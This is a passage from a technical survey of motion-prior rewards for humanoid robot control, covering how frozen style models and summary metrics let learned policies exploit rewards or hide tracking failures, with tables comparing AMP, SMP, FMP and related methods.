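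Heavy noise hides the details of the motion, while light noise reveals jitter but makes the estimate unreliable for unfamiliar movements. Mu and colleagues average the error over three fixed noise levels. When they scored the same clip 1,024 times, the variance of the error was 0.00001, compared with 1.14 when the noise level was chosen at random.

SMP and AMP had the same average position error, 0.046 m, on six single-clip skills. SMP was better at running, while AMP was better at the backflip and the spin kick. The table compares their task returns as a share of the maximum. The first three tasks used recordings of running, and the last used three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

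| Task | No style reward | AMP | AMP with a frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reach a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodge a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Move at a target speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The difference was largest in the dodging task. SMP's characters learned to jump and duck out of the way, although the recordings contained no such movements. A discriminator that trains alongside the policy would soon learn to score dodges low, because they occur only in the policy's motion. A frozen model doesn't adapt, so a new movement can keep scoring well throughout training, whether it is useful or ugly.

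SMP also takes more computing than AMP. Training one policy to reach a location while lifting its knees high took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP.

### Frozen models that produce a reference

In FMP, Cheng and colleagues generate the repaired copy explicitly with a flow matching model. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that moves a noisy sample towards the data in a few steps. The program mixes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of motion with noise, the model turns the mixture back into a natural motion, and the reward measures how far the robot's motion was from the result. A designer can inspect this reference to see which joints the reward would correct.

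Cheng and colleagues compared several style rewards on a simulated Unitree G1. The table gives the Fréchet distance to the recordings. For tennis, each style reward also received information about the approaching ball.

| Style reward | Distance, reaching a goal | Distance, steering | Distance, tennis | Tennis balls hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 | 311 | 8% |
| AMP | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 59% |
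| AMP with a frozen discriminator | 316 | 253 | not tested | not tested |
| SMP | 5.8 | 4.1 | 17.9 | 80% |
| FMP | 5.4 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 81% |

AMP's motion was the closest to the recordings in every test, probably because its discriminator keeps learning to detect differences that a frozen model misses. In tennis, the frozen models let the policy depart further from the recordings and produced better players.

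### Reconstruction error as a reward

*Morph* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler frozen model. Text-to-motion generators often produce motions that float or slide, and Morph repairs their output by training a policy to imitate it in a simulator. The policy's reward combines a tracking reward, an energy penalty and a reward from the frozen model, a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code, most accurately when the input resembles its training data.

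Morph's autoencoder learns the change in the body's state from one step to the next. The reward is

reward = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−error))

where the error is the difference between the actual change and its reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction earns 0.5, an error of 1 earns 0.27 and an error of 3 earns 0.05. The tracking reward has a maximum of 1, so copying the reference still matters more.

Adding the autoencoder reward lowered the Fréchet distance to recorded motion from 0.276 to 0.074 and the share of failed imitations from 3.6% to 1.5%. In a separate comparison, an adversarial reward did almost as well as the autoencoder, with a distance of 0.194 against 0.172 and a failure rate of 1.55% against 1.52%. Using a learned style reward seems to matter much more than freezing it. The test is weak evidence about a frozen reward used alone, because the tracking reward already penalizes most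 of the ways a policy could exploit the autoencoder.

### Scores far from the recordings

Like a discriminator, a frozen model is reliable only for motion similar to its training data. Adding noise to that data extends the range, but random noise differs from a policy's mistakes. Suppose a motion has 100 features, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. A typical noisy sample is then about 1 unit from the recording, with the error spread over all the features. A policy that makes an error of 1 unit in a single joint is just as far away, but the noise would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to produce that sample, so the network will almost never have trained on anything like it.

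Cheng and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They distorted natural motions and measured how well their frozen model repaired them. The model removed almost all jitter, which resembles random noise. It also brought exaggerated poses and falls closer to the recordings, but they remained noticeably different.

Cheng and colleagues consider such partial repairs useful because they give the policy a reachable target. But FMP scores the gap between the motion and its repaired copy, so a bad motion scores well if the model barely changes it. This is more likely when the program adds less noise, because more of the original motion survives. Adding more noise strengthens the correction but can replace the motion with one unrelated to what the robot is doing.

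Motion generators can exploit a learned reward in a similar way when they are tuned on it. *EasyTune* (2026) tested a reward model that scored real motion above generated motion in 48 of 50 pairs. Even so, fitting a generator too closely to the reward could produce motion that matched the text but was physically unrealistic. The pairs used ordinary generated motion, so the test did not cover motion optimized for a high score.

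### Why standing still can score best

A frozen model can give a higher reward for standing still than for moving, even when most of the recordings show movement. One reason is that standing poses vary much less than walking poses. Suppose half of the recorded frames show standing and half show walking, but the walking poses cover ten times as large a range. The data are then ten times as dense around each standing pose, so a reward equal to the log density is 2.3 higher for standing. A policy would get the highest return by standing all the time.

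An ideal discriminator corrects this, because it lowers the reward for any motion that the policy overuses. With a cross-entropy loss, its raw score is

log(frequency in the recordings) − log(frequency in the policy's motion)

NEAR's ideal energy contains only the first term, blurred by noise, so nothing in it discourages a policy from repeating the most common motion.

A second reason is that noise blurs distinct poses together. In a walk, each leg swings forwards and backwards. If the recordings contained only hip angles of +25° and −25°, noise with a standard deviation of 25° or more would merge them into a single peak at 0°, with the legs together. Mu and colleagues also warn that heavy noise can push a policy towards generic or averaged behaviour. In their tests, using only high noise levels raised the cartwheel's position error from 0.043 to 0.172 m but didn't harm the run or the backflip.

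Morph's autoencoder probably has a similar bias. A motionless body doesn't change between steps, and zero change is easy to reconstruct because it is close to the average change in most recordings.

Several results suggest that policies do exploit this. With one randomly chosen noise level, SMP's backflip policies tended to stand still or fall backwards, and the position error was 0.195 m, compared with 0.069 m for three fixed levels. NEAR's slow mummy walk may be another case, although the speed varied so much between runs that some policies probably walked fairly normally. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026) tunes a dance generator, mainly with a reward for how well a simulated character can imitate the dance. Standing still is easy to imitate, and the paper found that frozen or slow motions received high rewards, so it added an anti-freezing reward.

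Even when the policy keeps moving, it may settle on one kind of movement. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP is prone to mode collapse, especially with large datasets. FMP adds another cause by starting its reference from the policy's own motion. A robot that plays a forehand tends to get a repaired forehand as its reference, even if the command was for a backhand. Cheng and colleagues measured the imbalance between the two strokes on a scale from 0 (equal success at both) to 1 (success at only one). The imbalance rose from 0.24 when the starting mixture was 80% noise to 0.73 when it was 20% noise.

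### Freezing a discriminator

The simplest way to get a frozen reward would be to reuse a discriminator trained with AMP. Mu and colleagues tried this by training new policies on the same task with such a discriminator. Across 12 walking styles, a classifier recognized the intended style in 96% of the motion from both ordinary AMP and SMP, but in only 21% of the motion from policies trained with a frozen discriminator.

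When the target style was a walk with the arms spread like an aeroplane's wings, policies trained with the frozen discriminator performed the task as well as those trained with AMP but never showed the style. The discriminator's accuracy also fell as the policies trained, which means the policies were finding unnatural movements that it scored as recorded motion.

This failure suggests that discriminators lose some of what they learned earlier in training. The discriminator had once guided an untrained policy to the right style, so it must have penalized at least some clumsy motion. Its scores for those early mistakes may have drifted by the end of training. Ordinary AMP keeps training the discriminator, so it can correct such drift if the policy returns to the mistakes, which is impossible once the discriminator is frozen.

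SMP and NEAR are more reliable when frozen because they learn to measure how natural a motion is at many distances from the data, and their training doesn't depend on any policy's mistakes. But SMP can still miss sliding feet or a limp, because it uses nearly the same motion features as AMP and a window of only ten frames. If one policy can exploit such a gap, every later policy trained with the same model can too.

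These rewards also aren't completely fixed. NEAR compares each reward with the policy's recent average, and SMP divides its errors by their running mean. The same motion can therefore earn different rewards at different times, and a steady reward doesn't show that the motion is good. Cheng and colleagues compute the running mean only during the first part of training and then freeze it.

*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* keeps SMP's model frozen but trains a small additional network alongside the policy to give more weight to recordings that suit the current task. This increased the return and sped up learning on all five tasks tested. The additional network learns to remove noise only from recorded motion, so it doesn't learn to reject motions the policy produces to exploit the reward. It also uses the policy's most successful attempts to decide which recordings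 are relevant, and some of those attempts could be exploits.

A designer can test a frozen reward before training any policy, which isn't possible with AMP. Clips of a character standing still, sliding its feet or falling should score clearly worse than natural motion at every noise level in use. If one scores well, the designer can add a separate penalty or retrain the model. The test covers only the faults the designer thinks of, so the designer still needs to check the finished policies on video.

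## Error averages, success rates and training gates that hide failures

Most exploits are visible on video, but modern controllers track too many clips for anyone to watch them all, so designers rely on summary numbers. These numbers often miss the same failures as the reward, because both are usually computed from the same joint angles and positions and averaged in similar ways. A policy can therefore score well on both while neglecting something the reward gives little weight.

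Luo and colleagues, for example, judge success by almost the same 0.5 m limit that they use to end training episodes, so a fault too small to end an episode will rarely count as a failure in their results.

### A gate that let every attempt through

Many systems raise the difficulty of training in steps, and a gate tests recent performance before each one. Bora taught the simulated humanoid to lift one leg by starting with a small version of the movement. The program enlarged the movement whenever the joint error, averaged over all tracked joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (14°).

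An average like this dilutes an error in a single joint. Suppose one of n joints misses its target by e for a fraction ρ of the motion, and no other error exceeds ε. Then

average error ≤ ρe/n + ε

and a gate with threshold τ accepts any miss smaller than n(τ − ε)/ρ. With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians, a miss lasting 30% of the motion and no other errors, the gate accepts anything up to 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. Even if all the other errors were 0.05 radians, it would accept 6.7. No hip can turn that far, so the gate cannot reject any failure of this kind.

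Bora's policy kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59°). But the logged average error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians. The training gate never held the policy back and enlarged the movement seven times, about as fast as its time limit allowed. A rule against falling didn't catch the failure because the robot stayed upright.

Lowering the threshold would not have been a good solution, because a threshold strict enough to reject the failed leg lift could easily reject good motion too. Sleiman and colleagues measured an average joint error of 0.057 radians when the real Atlas walked successfully, although the robots and motions differ.

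Bora instead uses the peak error over the joints that the motion moves. In the failed lift, this was about 1 radian, four times the threshold. Bora also adds a contact test, in which the lifted foot must carry less than 1 N for a minimum fraction of the swing and reach a minimum height. A policy that leaves the foot on the ground therefore fails, even if it matches the rest of the pose.

But peak errors can flag successful motions as failures. A table-tennis motion on the real G1 had an average joint error of 0.108 radians and a peak of 2.483 radians (142°), yet Sleiman and colleagues counted it as a success. Ignoring errors that last only a few frames would reduce this problem.

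Contact tests take more work, because the designer must write one for each skill and check that a policy can pass it. One of Bora's tests required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing. When Bora played back the reference at half size, the foot was in the air for only about 30%, so a policy that followed the reference perfectly could have failed. Playing back the reference once at each level of difficulty before training reveals whether it passes the test.

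Bora also recommends logging how often a gate holds the policy back. If the gate never does, passing it doesn't show whether the policy has learned the skill.

### Movement that comes only from noise

Statistics logged during training measure the policy together with the random noise in its actions. In Bora's log, the lifted foot reached 61 to 69% of its target height. The same policy did not lift the foot at all when Bora ran it without noise.

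The noise had shifted the ankle's target angle by about 40°, compared with 6° at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre of mass, which the program recorded as height. The foot was still carrying about 360 N, roughly half of the robot's weight. Collecting more samples would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely.

The remedy is to replay the policy without noise and count height only while the foot carries less than 1 N. This requires one extra replay for each reported result. The replays should still vary the starting states and pushes, because one undisturbed run provides little information about robustness.

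The timing of those pushes also affects the measured fall rate. Bora first reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them at the same moment, so every robot was pushed at the same point in its stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while one of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. Testing more robots would not have corrected this. When Bora spread the pushes randomly over one second, 3% of walking robots fell at 0.5 m/s and 47% at 2.0 m/s, averaged over four directions.

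### What counts as a success

In motion tracking, the success rate is usually the share of clips in which the average distance between the body and the reference never exceeds 0.5 m. Luo and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the character loses its balance or lags far behind. *Ada-BFM* (2026), which trains humanoids to interact with objects and terrain, still uses the 0.5 m limit.

Bora's failed leg lift would probably pass a check on average error. Suppose the clip raises a foot by 0.3 m and the robot leaves that foot on the ground. If two links of the foot are each off by 0.3 m, the knee is off by 0.15 m and the other links match the clip, the average error over 24 links is about 0.03 m.

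*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a stricter rule that fails a clip if any link is more than 0.5 m from its target. An average can no longer hide a large error in one limb, but a foot that is 0.3 m off still passes.

In the PHUMA experiments, Lee and colleagues still used the average error but lowered the limit to 0.15 m. The table shows how policies trained on four datasets performed under both limits when a simulated G1 followed 504 newly recorded videos.

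| Training data | Success at 0.5 m | Success at 0.15 m |
|---|---|---|
| LaFAN1 | 78.2% | 28.4% |
| Humanoid-X | 84.1% | 39.1% |
| AMASS | 92.3% | 70.2% |
| PHUMA | 93.7% | 82.9% |

The gap between the best two policies is 1.4 percentage points under the loose limit and 12.7 under the strict one. On clips with horizontal movement, the Humanoid-X policy's success rate fell from 76.2% under the loose limit to 6.5% under the strict one, so in nearly all of its successes under the loose limit, the body's average distance from the reference exceeded 15 cm at some point. But the leg lift would pass even the strict limit, because its average error is 3 cm.

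In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plot the success rate for many limits instead of choosing one, which needs no extra simulation. They also report an error weighted toward the body parts that move most, which should make a missing leg lift more visible.

Some failure rules check only height. SONIC, a large tracking controller for humanoids, counts a clip as failed if the pelvis, a hand or a foot is more than 0.25 m too high or too low. A robot that marches on the spot while the reference walks away could pass, because those parts stay at about the right height.

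*SONIC-K1* (2026), which adapts SONIC to a smaller robot, reports success rates under several rules. In one simulator, the policy stayed up in 98.4% of clips and passed the height rule in 97.4%. In another, it passed a stricter version in 93.1% of clips, which also requires each foot to stay within 0.2 m of its reference position. An earlier policy trained on only ten clips reached 63.6% under the stricter rule, so a large part of the test set must be fairly easy.

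### Clips missing from the average

Researchers often report tracking errors only for the clips that a policy completed. Each policy's error is then averaged over a different set of clips, so a policy that fails all the hard clips may have the lowest error.

When Lee and colleagues gave a tracking policy information about upcoming poses, its success rate on the test set rose from 47% to 79%, but its average position error barely changed, from 116 to 112 mm. The 116 mm average leaves out the clips that the policy failed without this information, which were more than half of the test set and included many that it completed with the information.

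Stopping each run at the first failure has a similar effect. *HIGenNTO* (2026) explains that a policy that fails early gets its score almost entirely from the easy opening of each clip. The paper therefore records failures but plays every clip to the end. But a robot lying on the floor can then dominate the average error, so the designer has to report falls separately.

*MimicAll* (2026), which tests one tracking policy on many robot bodies, reports how long the robot tracks each clip and whether it falls. It also checks whether contacts with the ground were intended. A contact counts as intended if, at some point in the quarter-second before or after it, the same body part in the reference is within 3 cm of the ground.

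Averaging over clips can hide a complete failure too. If a policy always succeeds at 14 motions and always fails a fifteenth, its average success rate is 93.3%. In ZEST, Sleiman and colleagues therefore also report the minimum and the 10th percentile, which showed the full method's advantage on the hardest motions.

Measuring success on individual clips reliably takes many runs, and ZEST's 10,000 per motion are practical only in simulation. Jiang and colleagues ran each training clip ten times and counted it as solved if at least eight runs succeeded. A clip with a true success rate of 70% would pass this test 38% of the time. The worst clip may be a faulty recording or a physically impossible motion, so Jiang and colleagues analyse such cases separately.

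### Errors measured from the pelvis

Many papers report pose error relative to the pelvis:

error = average over joints of |(joint − pelvis) − (reference joint − reference pelvis)|

Moving the whole body shifts the joints and pelvis equally, so this pelvis-relative error hides drift across the floor, just as AMP's version hides sliding feet. Some versions, including Ada-BFM's, also remove differences in heading, so they miss a robot gradually turning off course.

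*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* reports that its main policy's pelvis was on average 19.7 cm from its reference position, while the error for the torso and limbs was 4.4 cm. The limbs move with the pelvis, so the 4.4 cm figure can't include most of the pelvis's drift.

In the same comparison, an existing controller, TWIST2, had the lowest position error for the torso and limbs, at 3.9 cm, and would have ranked first on that measure alone. But it left the pelvis 26.0 cm out of place, and its joint velocity error was 81% higher than the main policy's.

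Reporting the global error alongside the pelvis-relative error reveals drift. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot it requires cameras or another way to measure the robot's position in the room. Lee and colleagues had no motion-capture equipment for their hardware tests, so they could report only the pelvis-relative error.

### Errors that ignore timing

AMP's characters aren't synchronized with a clip, so Peng and colleagues used dynamic time warping to align the motions before measuring the pose error. This method matches the two motions' poses in order, can hold either motion at a pose while the other advances, and chooses the matching with the smallest total error.

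If a character performs a dance at half speed, the method can match each recorded pose to two of the character's poses, and the error stays close to zero. A tennis swing that comes a second late can also have almost no error. AMP's discriminator might detect the slow dance from its joint velocities, but it doesn't detect the late swing either.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combines the earth mover's distance, which tolerates small timing differences, with a 0.5 m success rule, which does not. The earth mover's distance is the least total change needed to turn one collection of poces into another. A motion that is slightly early or late can do well on this measure and still fail the success rule. If the two measures disagree on many clips, the designer should check the timing. With time warping, the designer can also limit how far the alignment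 may shift, or report the shift next to the error, without new runs.

### A discriminator kept out of training

The discriminator's score is an unreliable measure of quality, though it is convenient because the training program already computes it. Scores from different runs are not comparable, as the comparison of PPO with soft actor-critic showed, and a policy can score well by using any exploit that the discriminator has not yet learned to detect.

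A fairer method is to train a new discriminator after all the policies are finished. It learns to distinguish held-out recordings from the motion of every policy in the comparison, and no policy trains on its score. Mu and colleagues found that a frozen AMP discriminator accepted motion in which a separate classifier seldom detected the intended style, which shows why an independent check is useful.

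Keeping recordings for evaluation leaves fewer for training, which matters most for small datasets. The new discriminator may also separate the policies from the recordings by an irrelevant detail, such as a fixed difference in pelvis height. If it receives the same features as the old one, it will miss the same errors. Giving it foot contacts and several seconds of motion would help it detect sliding and limps. If designers keep choosing policies by its score, they will also gradually select policies that it wrongly scores well.

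### Asking people

In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compare pairs of simulated motions, each up to five seconds long. The raters first considered whether either robot failed or lost its balance, then looked for jitter, foot sliding and unnatural movement. Liu and colleagues trained a network on about 12,000 of these pairs to predict which motion people would prefer. The network's score, HumanScore, runs from 0 to 100.

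The table shows how often several measures agreed with the raters on pairs kept out of training. Random guessing would agree half the time.

| Measure | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% |
| Body position error | 84.1% |
| Joint velocity error | 84.0% |
| Joint angle error | 80.5% |
| Foot contact accuracy | 78.8% |
| Average joint acceleration | 69.3% |

The ordinary errors agree fairly well with the raters, so they are still useful for finding large differences, but they can rank good controllers wrongly. On motions that involve interacting with objects or the surroundings, TWIST2 had a smaller joint error than SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians) and completed 91.3% of the clips, but its HumanScore was 28.3, compared with 54.6 for SONIC. Foot contact accuracy agreed with the raters less often than joint error did, so a contact test can add to a pose measure but can't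 replace it.

HumanScore was trained on data from the same four controllers that Liu and colleagues then ranked, and it may be less reliable for new kinds of faults. They list using HumanScore as a training reward as future work. If a policy is trained to maximize HumanScore, the score will no longer be an independent test of that policy.

People also miss physical faults. *PP-Motion* (2025) describes a pair of generated motions in which raters preferred the one that floats and slides in a simulator over the more physically plausible one. Human judgement is also slow, since comparing 12,000 pairs at 20 seconds each would take about 67 hours.

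### Trials on real robots

Tracking errors measured in an undisturbed simulation can miss weaknesses that appear on a real robot. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* compared two policies with similar tracking errors in simulation, one of which had been trained with random forces applied to the robot's hands. When each policy controlled the real G1 as it held out an arm with a 4 kg load, the elbow moved by 6.6° with that training and by 15.5° without it.

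In another hardware test, average torque did not show the difference between two policies with different motor settings. During a crouch, they averaged 4.52 and 4.53 newton-metres, but their peaks were 54.5 and 75.2, and the ankles oscillated more under the second policy.

These hardware comparisons rest on very few runs, and the load test included only one controlled run per policy. Sleiman and colleagues report five successful box climbs in a row, but that still leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a policy that succeeds only 55% of the time would complete all five climbs in one series out of 20. They learned more by changing the conditions. The G1 kept succeeding when they moved its starting position by up to 10 cm or attached 2 kg to its torso, but some attempts failed when it started outside the range used in training.

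Sensors also limit what can be measured. Spot rotated too fast for its motion sensor during a barrel roll, so Sleiman and colleagues had to leave the rotation out of the sensor data. The robot completed the roll, but they could not tell from its own measurements how closely it followed the reference in mid-air.
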